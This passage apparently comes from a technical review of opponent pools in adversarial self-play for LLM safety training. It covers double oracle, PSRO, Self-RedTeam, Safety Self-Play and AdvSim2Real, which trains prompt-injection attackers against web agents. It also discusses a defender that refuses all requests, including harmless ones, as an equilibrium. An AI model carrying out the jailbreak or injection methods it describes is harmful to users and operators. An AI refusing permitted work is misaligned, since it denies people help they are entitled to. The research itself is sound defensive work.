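| 2 | 90% | 10% | 90% | Specialist 2 |
| 3 | 36.7% | 30% | 76.7% | Generalist, attack 3 |
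| 4 | 30% | 30% | 80% | Attack 4 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 22.1% | 47.9% | Specialist 3 |
| 6 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | Nothing |

The value of the restricted game fluctuates above and below the true value. Round 4 looks like a success because a generalist holds every known attack to 30%. Only the 80% upper bound shows the problem, and it comes entirely from the search for a new attack.

This run had to find all eight strategies before it could stop, which is the worst case. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that double oracle is then slower than solving the whole game directly, but it did much better on their own problems. In one with 328 possible sensor placements, it stopped after 47 rounds, so it needed fewer than 50 of the placements. It took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the game directly.

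For language models, the main problem is the exact attack oracle, because nobody has a procedure that finds the best attack on a language model. The finite list is a smaller problem. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, but so many that a guarantee of finishing eventually has no practical value. A trained attacker finds some attack, but its ASR is only a lower bound on the worst case, so missing the best attack always makes the defender look safer than it is. For example, if training misses attack 4 in round 4, the apparent upper bound is 30% instead of 80%, and the method stops with the generalist.

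### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning. In its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a strategy is a whole trained model. Each side starts with one model that acts at random. In every round, each side trains a new model against opponents drawn from a mixture of the other side's saved models. The developer then adds the new models to the pool, plays them against the saved opponents to complete the table of results, and uses that table to choose the next mixture. For red-teaming, this would be the cross-play table.

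The choice of mixture determines what kind of training this is. Several familiar methods are special cases:

| Each side trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The other side's current model, while it is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Only the other side's newest finished model | Iterated best response |
| All the other side's finished models equally | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium mixture of the restricted game | Double oracle |

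The first two train only against the latest opponent. MAGIC uses a frozen attacker, so it is close to iterated best response. Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, updates both roles at the same time, so it resembles independent reinforcement learning.

PSRO's only guarantee comes from double oracle, and it applies to finite, two-player, zero-sum games when the mixture is the equilibrium of the restricted game, the results in the table are exact, and each new model is an exact best response. Reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce an exact best response, so the case for using PSRO with large models depends on experiments.

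Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO on Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, where they could calculate exploitability. Their measure adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best response. In the invented game, if the defender plays the generalist and the attacker plays the even mixture of the first three attacks, the ASR is 30%. The attacker could gain 50 points by switching to attack 4 and the defender could gain nothing, so the measure is 50. The generalist's exploitability contributes 37.5 points and the attacker's contributes 12.5.

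In the poker experiments, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but it then levelled off, and fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. PSRO still did better against a set of fixed opponents, even though it was easier to exploit. Most red-teaming tests use fixed sets of attacks, so they could also give the better score to the more exploitable method.

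The equilibrium mixture can leave out some saved opponents completely, so a model trained against it may never learn to handle them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every saved opponent a minimum chance of selection.

They also compared the final mixture with the newest model on its own, in a game where two agents tag each other with beams of light. They trained pairs of agents in separate runs and swapped partners between runs. The percentages below show how much less combined reward the pairs earned after the swap.

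| Map | Independent learning | PSRO variant, full mixture | PSRO variant, newest model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The variant trains ten levels of models in parallel, each against the levels below it and copies of its own. Its newest model kept much of the benefit of pool training on all three maps, though it lost about three times as much as the mixture on two of them and did slightly better than the mixture on the third. This is fairly good evidence that the last model trained against a pool overfits less than a model trained without one. But the experiment used partners from other runs, not opponents trained to find the model's weaknesses, so it doesn't measure the worst case.

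### Is a defender at equilibrium safe against any input?

Liu and colleagues prove the stronger claim that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The game is zero-sum.
- An unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe response earns at least 0.
- A refusal counts as safe and earns 0, since it is harmless but unhelpful.

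To prove this by contradiction, suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would hold the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward at equilibrium must be −1. But the defender could raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything while the attacker's strategy stayed the same, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

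This is correct for the game as defined, but it works because refusal is a perfect defence. The invented game has no such defence. Adding one, with an attack success rate of 0% against all four attacks, would cut the game's value from 42.5% to zero, and the only equilibrium defender would refuse everything. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender stays useful, which is the hard part of safety training.

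The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models sample their responses. With sampling, the argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a safe and helpful answer to some prompt earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns −1, and the defender gives the safe answer two-thirds of the time and the unsafe one otherwise. Its average reward is (2/3 × 0.5) − 1/3 = 0. If the value of the game is 0, the attacker gains nothing by sending this prompt, so the pair can still be at equilibrium even though a third of the defender's responses to it are unsafe.

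"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Self-RedTeam trains only against the latest opponent, so neither Robinson's theorem nor McMahan and colleagues' guarantees that it reaches an equilibrium.

### The objection that refusing everything is also an equilibrium

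*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) raises two objections. One is that the equilibria include a defender that refuses everything. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than a refusal, the defender can't gain by answering. The attacker can't push a refusing defender's payoff below 0, so neither can do better by changing strategy.

The defender at the other extreme answers every harmless request helpfully and handles every malicious one safely. Both defenders earn 0 against an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, so the reward can't distinguish the useful model from the useless one.

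An appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper gives a partial answer. It reinterprets the game so that the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender may not refuse them, which excludes a defender that refuses everything. Self-RedTeam's penalty for refusing harmless requests also discourages this strategy. If the defender always refused, the attacker would do better by sending harmless requests, and the defender would then do better by answering them.

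Liu and colleagues hold that the theorem applies unchanged to this constrained game, but the proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which the new rules forbid. The proof works if the defender can instead switch to a policy that answers all harmless requests safely and refuses all others. The theorem therefore has to assume that such a policy is available, even though telling harmless requests from harmful ones is much of what safety training is meant to achieve.

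In practice, Self-RedTeam has not made models refuse everything. La Malfa and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. After Self-RedTeam training, the share of requests the models answered fell slightly, from 96.0% to 93.2% for the smallest model, from 91.2% to 88.8% for the middle one and from 98.4% to 96.8% for the largest.

### When one model plays both roles

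La Malfa and colleagues also object that a single model playing both roles can end up agreeing with itself. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing alone, but when attacker and defender share the same weights, neither can change alone. When an attack fails, training makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely but also trains the defender to resist it. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these updates conflict in the shared weights, leaving a weak attacker that puts little pressure on the defender.

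Their mathematical argument for this is not convincing by itself. They show that a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker's reward, but in a zero-sum game, any improvement in the defender lowers the attacker's reward against it, even if the two are separate models. Self-RedTeam also gives the model different instructions for each role and scales the two roles' rewards separately, so the roles can behave differently despite sharing weights. Liu and colleagues found more varied attacks with self-play than with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which counts against a complete collapse.

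The experiments are better evidence. La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains a separate low-rank adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here 0.9% to 3.3% of the model's size. The researchers gave attackers trained with each method 100 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether the target gave substantive harmful help. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

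| Attacker and target | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker, original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS attacker, original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS attacker, Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because both attackers face the same target and the ABS attacker is clearly stronger. The last two rows change both the attacker and the defender, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to each.

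Results are mixed on whether a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the attack success rate against the smallest model was 88.5% after Self-RedTeam, which shares weights between attacker and defender, and 72.1% after ABS, which separates them. Self-RedTeam did better for the middle model (72.6% versus 75.6%) and the largest (66.1% versus 70.6%). Separating the weights helped only the smallest model, but it should have helped all three if sharing them badly weakened the defender's training. Larger models may have enough capacity to play both roles well.

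The comparison also changes two things at once, because ABS separates the roles and trains small adapters instead of the full model. Adapters keep a model closer to its original behaviour, which could by itself explain why ABS better preserved the smallest model's reasoning scores. They also made training less stable, and some runs ended up producing nonsense such as rows of exclamation marks. Training two separate full-sized models in the same way would be a cleaner test of whether sharing weights is the problem.

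ABS also leaves the game unchanged, so the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything remains. It doesn't protect against forgetting either, because each adapter trains against the current version of the other. But an old attacker saved as an adapter takes a small fraction of the storage of a full model, so an opponent pool built on ABS would need little storage. La Malfa and colleagues list mixtures of attackers as future work.

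## What to keep: past attackers, stored attacks or past defenders

An opponent pool often costs more to use than to store, because each use of a past opponent requires a response from the current model and a score from the judge. Both the cost and what the model can learn from the pool depend on whether the developer keeps whole attackers, the text of their attacks or whole defenders.

| Kept in the pool | How training uses it | Main cost | Typical failure |
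|---|---|---|---|
| Past attacker | It writes a new attack for the current defender | Loading and running a second model | It has narrowed to a few kinds of attack |
| Attack text | The current defender faces the same text again | Rerunning the defender to see whether the attack still works | The defender learns the wording and misses the trick behind it |
| Past defender | The current attacker practises on it | Running an old model whose responses train only the attacker | The attacker learns to beat defences that are no longer in use |

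### Past attackers and the text of their attacks

An attacker with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An attack of 500 tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 2 kilobytes, so around eight million attacks would fit in the same space. The attacker would need roughly 150 to 500 megabytes if it were saved as an adapter of the size La Malfa and colleagues used.

Replaying stored attacks takes less computation than running past attackers, but the size of the saving depends on the task. In a chat, the attack may be as long as the defender's response, so replaying it can save about half of the writing. The saving is much smaller for agents. In *AdvSim2Real*, the attacker writes one injection per training run, while the agent takes up to 12 actions, a 14-billion-parameter model simulates the page after each action, and a 27-billion-parameter judge grades the run.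 Replaying a stored injection saves only the attacker's step, which takes the least computation.

A saved attacker takes more resources than a stored attack but can adapt its attacks to the situation. If it has collapsed to a single attack, keeping it has little advantage over storing that attack. The MAGIC attackers that Yu and colleagues tested were much weaker after 300 training steps than after 150, so the latest checkpoint isn't always the best one to keep.

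Storing the text of an attack preserves it exactly. If a saved attacker writes a particular successful attack only 1% of the time, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of producing that attack again. A developer who wants to be sure that the defender faces the attack again should save the text.

### What a past defender is for

A past defender can't train the current one directly, because defenders don't attack. It can only give the attacker more varied practice, which helps the current defender only if it leads to better attacks. CoER keeps past models of both roles, while ARLAS, another method for training agents, keeps only past attackers.

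The invented game shows how past defenders can make training worse. Suppose the pool holds the three specialists, the current defender is the generalist, and the attacker trains against all four equally. On average, attacks 1 to 3 each succeed 45% of the time and attack 4 succeeds 35% of the time. The attacker therefore chooses one of the first three, which succeeds against the generalist 30% of the time, over attack 4, which would succeed against it 80% of the time. Attack 4 becomes the attacker's best choice only when the generalist makes up more than three-eighths of its opponents. A developer who keeps past defenders should reserve a large share of the attacker's practice for the current one.

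Training the attacker against past defenders also uses computing power inefficiently. A conversation between the newest attacker and the newest defender can train both models, but a conversation with a past defender trains only the attacker, even though the defender's response takes just as much computation to generate.

### The hall of fame and ensemble adversarial training

Researchers were saving past opponents before language models existed. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, evolved two populations of game-playing strategies against each other, using Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe as test games. They saved good players from earlier generations in a "hall of fame", which in today's terms is a pool of whole models. They tested new players against a sample from this pool as well as against current opponents.

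*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used a different kind of pool to train image classifiers. An attack on a classifier slightly changes an image's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. A fast attack uses the classifier's own weights to calculate a single step that should increase its error. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on these single-step attacks could make the calculation misleading without making the classifier robust. One classifier trained this way mislabelled 26.6% of images under the single-step attack, but 64.8% when the attacker made a small random change before the step.

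Their remedy was to mix in attacks calculated on other classifiers, whose weights stayed fixed. The classifier in training can't weaken these attacks, because it has no influence on the models that produce them. The table gives error rates for Inception v3 classifiers. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of the attacks calculated on models that played no part in training.

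| Training | Ordinary images | Attack calculated on the classifier itself | Worst attack from unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Attacks on itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Attacks on itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Attacks on itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The first two fixed models clearly helped against attacks from unseen models. The third hardly helped, and it reduced the share of attacks calculated on the current classifier from a third to a quarter. The error rate under those attacks then rose by 13 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and that extra variety added little. The same reasoning may favour stored attacks when one language model plays both attacker and defender, since later updates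 to the model can't weaken an attack already stored.

Fixed sources needed little computation during training because a developer can do their calculations in advance. But training took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the standard method, partly because the batches were smaller. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) also objects that the developer must first train the other models, and that the resulting attacks aren't varied enough.

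A classifier trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, scoring 95.3%. But Tramèr and colleagues reported from the start that when the attacker knew the classifiers' weights, attacks with a random first step worked about as well against the new classifiers as against the old one. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also lists such attacks as a way round the defence.

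Attacks from unseen models improved too. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) calculated attacks on a group of ordinary classifiers, with no knowledge of the defences, and reported an average success rate of 82% against eight leading defences. Although the average doesn't show how well each defence did, it shows that the threat that ensemble adversarial training was designed for had become much stronger. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers a future attack only if it is not much stronger, on average, than the attacks used in training. A pool of fixed attacks for a language model is likely to go out of date in the same way.

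### AdvSim2Real: running old attacks on the current agent

AdvSim2Real keeps the text of old attacks but not the results. Each round of its adversarial stage goes as follows:

1. A task-writing model proposes web tasks, and the current agent tries each one several times without an attack.
2. For tasks that the agent completes at least half the time, the software saves some of these clean runs.
3. The attacker proposes an injection and the step at which to insert it. The software replays each saved run up to that step, inserts the injection and lets the agent continue.
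4. The attacker earns a reward only if the injection appears on the page and a run that succeeded without it now fails. It therefore gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.
5. The updated attacker writes new attacks. The agent trains on these, together with attacks from earlier rounds and tasks without attacks.
6. The new attacks join the history.

Before training on an old attack, the current agent attempts the task under that attack several times. The share of successful runs, p, determines how much weight the task receives:

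weight = max(0.1, 1 − 2|p − ½|)

If the agent completes a task in three of six runs, the task gets a weight of 1. Five completions give a weight of one-third, and six give the minimum of 0.1. The agent then does new runs for training, and the training method compares each run's reward with the average for the same task. If every run earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that task.

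An old attack that the agent reliably resists therefore has almost no effect on training, but it stays in the history. If the agent starts to lose its resistance, some runs will fail and the attack will affect training again. This works less well if the agent loses its resistance completely between rounds, because when every run fails in the same way, the rewards are again identical and the agent gets no signal about what to do differently. This is a good reason to retest old attacks often, while some runs still succeed.

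Retesting takes a lot of compute. One recorded training iteration from an earlier stage, which had no attacks, took almost 21 hours on two large GPUs. In that iteration's first update of the agent, all the runs within each of 178 of the 300 groups got the same reward, so the agent learned nothing from those groups.

*AdvSim2Real* also tests the attacker saved after each adversarial round against the agent saved after each round. The results form a small cross-play table showing the percentage of tasks the agent completed under attack.

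| | Agent after round 1 | Agent after round 2 | Agent after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from round 1 | 55.1% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Attacker from round 2 | 52.7% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| Attacker from round 3 | 53.3% | 52.9% | 54.7% |

The agent's results against the first attacker improved over the later rounds, so there is no sign that it forgot how to handle that attacker. This is only weak evidence that keeping old attacks helped. *AdvSim2Real* has no comparison run without them, and because training lasted three rounds, the history never held more than two rounds of attacks during training. Repeated tests of the same agent also varied by several points, so the small changes in the other two rows could be noise.

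### Safety Self-Play: replaying the worst failures

Safety Self-Play, the method in Wang and colleagues' *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, keeps two pools. The defender practises on a pool of attacks that got past it, and the attacker retries a pool of harmful requests for which it failed to write a successful attack. A case enters a role's pool when that role's reward is below 0.5. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, that is a score of 4 or 5 for the defender's pool and 1 or 2 for the attacker's.

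To decide what to replay, Safety Self-Play uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours cases that went badly and cases it has rarely tried:

priority = (1 − r) + c √( ln N / (n + 1) )

Here r is the reward from the most recent attempt, n is the number of times training has replayed the case, and c, which the paper sets to √2, controls how strongly the rule favours neglected cases. The paper defines N in one place as the number of cases in the pool and in another as the total number of replays. Rules of this kind usually use the total number of replays, which makes the bonus for neglected cases grow slowly over time.

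The table shows four invented attacks in a pool of 80, with N = 80.

| Attack | Judge's score | r | n | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 + 2.96 = 3.71 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 + 1.48 = 2.48 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 + 1.71 = 2.46 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 + 0.99 = 1.99 |

Attack A comes first because training has never replayed it, even though B and D did more damage. Every attack in the defender's pool has a score of 4 or 5, so the first term is either 0.75 or 1. The second term varies much more, so at first the rule mostly ensures that each attack is replayed. Severity begins to matter after two or three replays, which is why B comes just ahead of C.

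After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and the case leaves the pool if the new reward is at least 0.5. In the paper's training run, both pools levelled off at about 80 cases after roughly 75 steps. Most of the early failures eventually left the defender's pool, but a few hard ones stayed until the end.

The rule for removing attacks has three weaknesses:

- **It relies on one attempt.** If an attack still works 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of leaving the pool at its first replay.
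- **It is more lenient than the paper's own tests.** A score of 3 gives the defender a reward of exactly 0.5, so the attack leaves the pool. But in the tests, Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack.
- **It doesn't protect against later forgetting.** Once the defender has learned to stop an attack, the attack is gone from the pool. If the defender later loses that resistance, training will notice only if the attacker happens to write something similar.

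The pool is therefore better suited to fixing persistent failures than to preserving old skills. Even so, it seems to help. Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a version without replay and a version that drew cases from the pool at random. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that succeeded, averaged over six types of attack.

| Defender | No replay | Random replay | Full method |
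|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Replay lowered the average for all four defenders, and the priority rule lowered it further, though only slightly for Mistral. In 4 of the 24 combinations of defender and attack, random replay did slightly better than the rule. Replay also adds training examples, so some of the gain over the version without replay may come from the extra training. Comparing replay with a version that used the same amount of computing on new attacks would show how much the old attacks contribute.

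The paper's other argument for the pool is weaker. Without the pool, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other as they rose and fell around 0.5, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a cycle of forgetting. But the two rewards for the same response add to 1, so they would mirror each other in any run. With the pool, both rewards rose overall. That can happen when each side also practises on different old cases, so it doesn't show that the defender kept its resistance to earlier attacks. A cross-play table would test directly whether it did.

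### Lifelong Safety Alignment: starting again with all the attacks

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) keeps both attacks and the strategies behind them. Each record holds the harmful request, a short description of the strategy, the text of the attack and the defender's response. Successful attacks go into one store and failures into another.

The attacker's first strategies come from another language model's summaries of ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker makes eight attempts per request in the first pass and one in each later pass. It reads its failed attempts, analyzes why they failed, and either revises the strategy or proposes a new one. It also trains on its successful attempts during this process.

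Wang, Qin and colleagues use only the successful attacks to train the defender. A separate model writes a refusal for each, and the defender learns to produce these refusals. In every round, they retrain the original defender, not the previous round's, on all the successes collected so far and 20,000 ordinary conversations. The defender learns to stop old and new attacks in the same training run, so its resistance to old attacks doesn't have to survive a long series of later updates.

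Storing attacks with refusals as their training targets also avoids retesting old attacks, since the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal whether or not the attack still works. But an agent facing a prompt injection has to finish its task, so a stored refusal would be no use as its training target. The training set also keeps growing, however. If each round adds one equal-sized batch of attacks and retrains on all of them, ten rounds process 55 batches, compared with 10 if each round used only the new attacks.

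Wang, Qin and colleagues ran two rounds. They tested with 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data and counted a request as a success if at least one of eight attempts worked. In the first round, training raised the attacker's success rate per request from 55% to 73%, and retraining the defender cut it to 4%. In the second round, the attacker's rate rose to 9%, and the defender reduced it to 7%.

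The low rates in the second round more likely reflect a stronger defender than a weaker attacker, because the attacker was probably still improving. Its ASR against a separate, fixed defender rose from 39% at the start to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second.

The strategies that worked also changed between rounds. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest category in the first round, at about a quarter of successful strategies, but made up less than 5% in the second. Old attacks are worth keeping because a defender trained only on the second round's successes would have had little practice against role-play, which outsiders could still try.

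Wang, Qin and colleagues don't report how the first-round attacker did against the final defender, which would be the most direct test of forgetting. The final defender did stop every test attack from six published methods, including one that had worked on the original defender 68.5% of the time. But two rounds are too few to show lasting protection, and the researchers warn that more rounds may bring back forgetting.

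The defender's average score on 11 tests of ordinary ability stayed at about 56%, but some individual scores changed a lot. Its score on school-level maths problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, while its score on one of two programming tests rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. A developer who retrains from the original model should check individual skills as well as the average.

### Which pool suits which budget and threat

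None of these papers compares saved attackers with stored attacks using equal resources, so the choice between them depends mostly on how each kind of pool works and what the developer is worried about.

For a chatbot on a small budget, stored attacks are the best place to start, especially if the main threat is people copying jailbreaks found online. The developer should keep attacks that the defender has learned to stop and regularly retest a sample of them, trying each one several times. Testing 1,000 attacks ten times each takes 10,000 responses, which is affordable for short chats. If training will last only a few rounds, retraining the original model on the full collection is a simple way to reduce forgetting.

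Stored text is less suitable when the defender will face people who reword an attack until it works. In that case it makes sense to save some attacker models as well, preferably as adapters and from several points in the run, before they have narrowed to a few tricks. Another option, which needs no extra model, is to store a description of each strategy, as Wang, Qin and colleagues do, and have the current attacker write new attacks based on it. This works only if the current attacker can still carry out the old strategy.

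The case for saving attackers is stronger when the model being trained is an agent. Writing a new injection takes little compute compared with a full run of the agent, and an old injection may not make sense on a different page. The developer should still keep the text of the most damaging attacks, because a saved attacker may not produce them again.

Past defenders are usually the last thing to add. They are most useful when the attacker does well against the current defender but badly against other models, or when the developer also plans to use the attacker to test other systems. A developer who only wants to release a robust defender will probably benefit more from using the same computing power on past attackers.

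## How to draw opponents from the pool and which to drop

A developer with a pool has to decide how much of the defender's training uses the newest attacker, how to choose among the older ones, and when to drop one. Most of the rules for this come from game-playing programs, which can play far more games than a language-model developer can run, so the settings that worked for them may not work for language models.

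### How much history the defender needs

Take the invented game with three attacks. Suppose the defender spends a share w of its practice on the latest attack and spreads the rest evenly over all three, including the latest. The specialist against the latest attack lets it through 10% of the time and has an average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt of 50% over the three. Its overall ASR is therefore

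10w + 50(1 − w) = 50 − 40w

The generalist's ASR is 30% at any w, which is lower than the specialist's only when w is below 50%. At w = 80%, the specialist's ASR is 18%, so the defender picks the specialist and the cycling continues, even though a fifth of the defender's practice comes from the pool. At w = 35%, the specialist's ASR is 36%, so the defender picks the generalist.

The threshold of one half is specific to this example. If the generalist's ASR were g%, it would win when w < (50 − g)/40. A generalist at 15% would win for any w below 87.5%, while one at 45% would win only below 12.5%. If some defence could hold all three attacks to 10%, any amount of history would be enough to favour it. So the less the defender's skills conflict, the less history it needs. The calculation also assumes exact best responses.

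Training against more past opponents doesn't always help, because each game against an old opponent replaces one against the newest. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training against earlier checkpoints with training against the current version in a card game, using two learning methods. Training against earlier checkpoints gave lower scores in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points for one method and 3.7 to 6.1 for the other. The paper attributes this to a weaker learning signal and notes that the variety of opponents might help in longer training.

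*Syllabus* (2024), a paper on training curricula, found no difference between three ways of choosing training opponents in a game of laser tag: using the agent's current version, drawing evenly from past versions, and favouring the harder past versions. But the test opponent acted at random, so it was unlikely to expose a skill the agent had forgotten.

### Drawing evenly from the whole pool

The simplest rule, also used in fictitious play, draws each of the N saved opponents with probability 1/N. It keeps every opponent in training and doesn't require estimating how dangerous each one is, but it wastes training on useless attackers.

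The rule also favours the oldest opponents over a whole run, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) points out. Suppose training adds one attacker per round and makes 100 draws from the pool each round. After ten rounds, the first attacker has been drawn about 293 times, the fifth 85 times and the tenth 10 times. The first attacker got all 100 draws in its first round because it was alone in the pool. The paper's remedy is to make later checkpoints more likely to be drawn. A developer can also reserve a fixed share of practice for the newest attacker and draw evenly from the pool for the rest.

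### Drawing from a recent window

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, limited the draw to recent opponents. If v is the number of the newest version, the opponent comes from

Uniform(δv, v), with δ between 0 and 1

Setting δ to 1 trains against only the latest version, setting it to 0 draws evenly from the whole history, and setting it to 0.5 draws evenly from the newest half. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule for separate checkpoints. To train version i, the method draws an opponent with equal probability from versions δ(i − 1), rounded up, through i − 1. With δ = 0.5 and i = 11, each of versions 5 to 10 has a one-sixth chance of being drawn.

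Bansal and colleagues tested four settings on simulated sumo, in which each player tries to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. They ran the test once with human-like bodies and once with four-legged "ants", each time having the agents trained under the four settings play each other. The table shows the average shares of wins and losses; the remaining games were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
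|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Agents trained only against the latest opponent won the least with both bodies, but the best window differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so practice against the oldest humanoids was wasted. They trained only one agent per setting and body, so small gaps, like those between the first three settings for the ant, could easily be luck.

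If this explanation is right, language-model attackers are probably closer to the ant than to the humanoid. An attacker usually starts from a model that can already write a plausible attack, so its early checkpoints are rarely as useless as those of a humanoid that falls over. That is a reason to prefer a long window, although results from a wrestling game are weak evidence about language models.

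A window fails when an attack returns after leaving it. In the three-attack game, specialist 2 and the generalist both have an average ASR of 30% over a window that covers only attacks 1 and 2. If the defender picks specialist 2, attack 3 succeeds 90% of the time and the cycle can continue. Only a window as long as the cycle reliably favours the generalist, and a developer doesn't know in advance how long a cycle will be.

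Bansal and colleagues also found that long training against one opponent led to overfitting, and that keeping a longer history of that opponent may not fix it. They therefore trained three agents together, each facing current and past versions of all three. With humanoid agents, the best from this joint training clearly beat the best from three separate runs, but with ant agents the two methods did about equally well. The researchers suspect that the ants in different runs behaved too similarly for the extra opponents to matter.

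### OpenAI Five's quality scores

Keeping only a window of recent opponents means judging their usefulness by age. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, instead used game results to learn which past versions of itself were still worth playing. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It played past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its last version.

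Each past opponent i has a quality score qᵢ, and its chance of selection is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (the sum of exp(qⱼ) over all past opponents j)

Every ten training iterations, a copy of the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the current agent loses to a past opponent, the score stays the same. If it wins, the score falls:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ), with η = 0.01

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for how rarely low-probability opponents play. If xᵢ is the current agent's win rate against opponent i, the average fall in qᵢ per game drawn from the pool is pᵢ × xᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = η xᵢ/N. Because pᵢ cancels out, how fast each score falls depends only on how often the current agent beats that opponent.

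The distribution of scores also shows how fast the agent is improving. The faster it improves, the sooner old opponents lose their share of the draw. Later in Berner and colleagues' run, the draw covered many more past versions, which they interpret as a sign that progress had slowed.

The rule has two weaknesses as a protection against forgetting. Scores never rise, so an opponent that starts winning again regains its share only as the other scores fall. A rarely drawn opponent can also drop almost entirely out of the draw after one defeat. With five opponents and pᵢ = 0.1%, a single win for the current agent lowers that opponent's score by 2, which cuts its weight to about a seventh.

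OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but 29 teams beat it at least once. This record is weak evidence about whether 20% was the right share of games to play against past versions, because Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed many details of the system without full comparisons. In the invented game, training against the latest attack 80% of the time would keep the cycle going. The same split may have been fine for Dota 2, where an agent can probably learn many skills without losing others.

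### AlphaStar's prioritized draw

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, calculates the draw directly from current win rates. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the method prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the current agent's estimated win rate against a past opponent, that opponent's probability is

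f(x) / (the sum of f over all past opponents)

The method uses two versions of f:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger k concentrates the draw on the hardest ones.
- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents at about the agent's own level.

For a defender, 1 − x is the attacker's ASR, so f_hard is the ASR raised to the power k. Vinyals and colleagues use f_hard by default because an even draw wastes many games on opponents the agent almost always beats. f_hard also pushes the agent to beat every opponent, whereas an even draw rewards only a good average. They use f_var for struggling agents because an agent that always loses learns little.

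### Five past attackers under three rules

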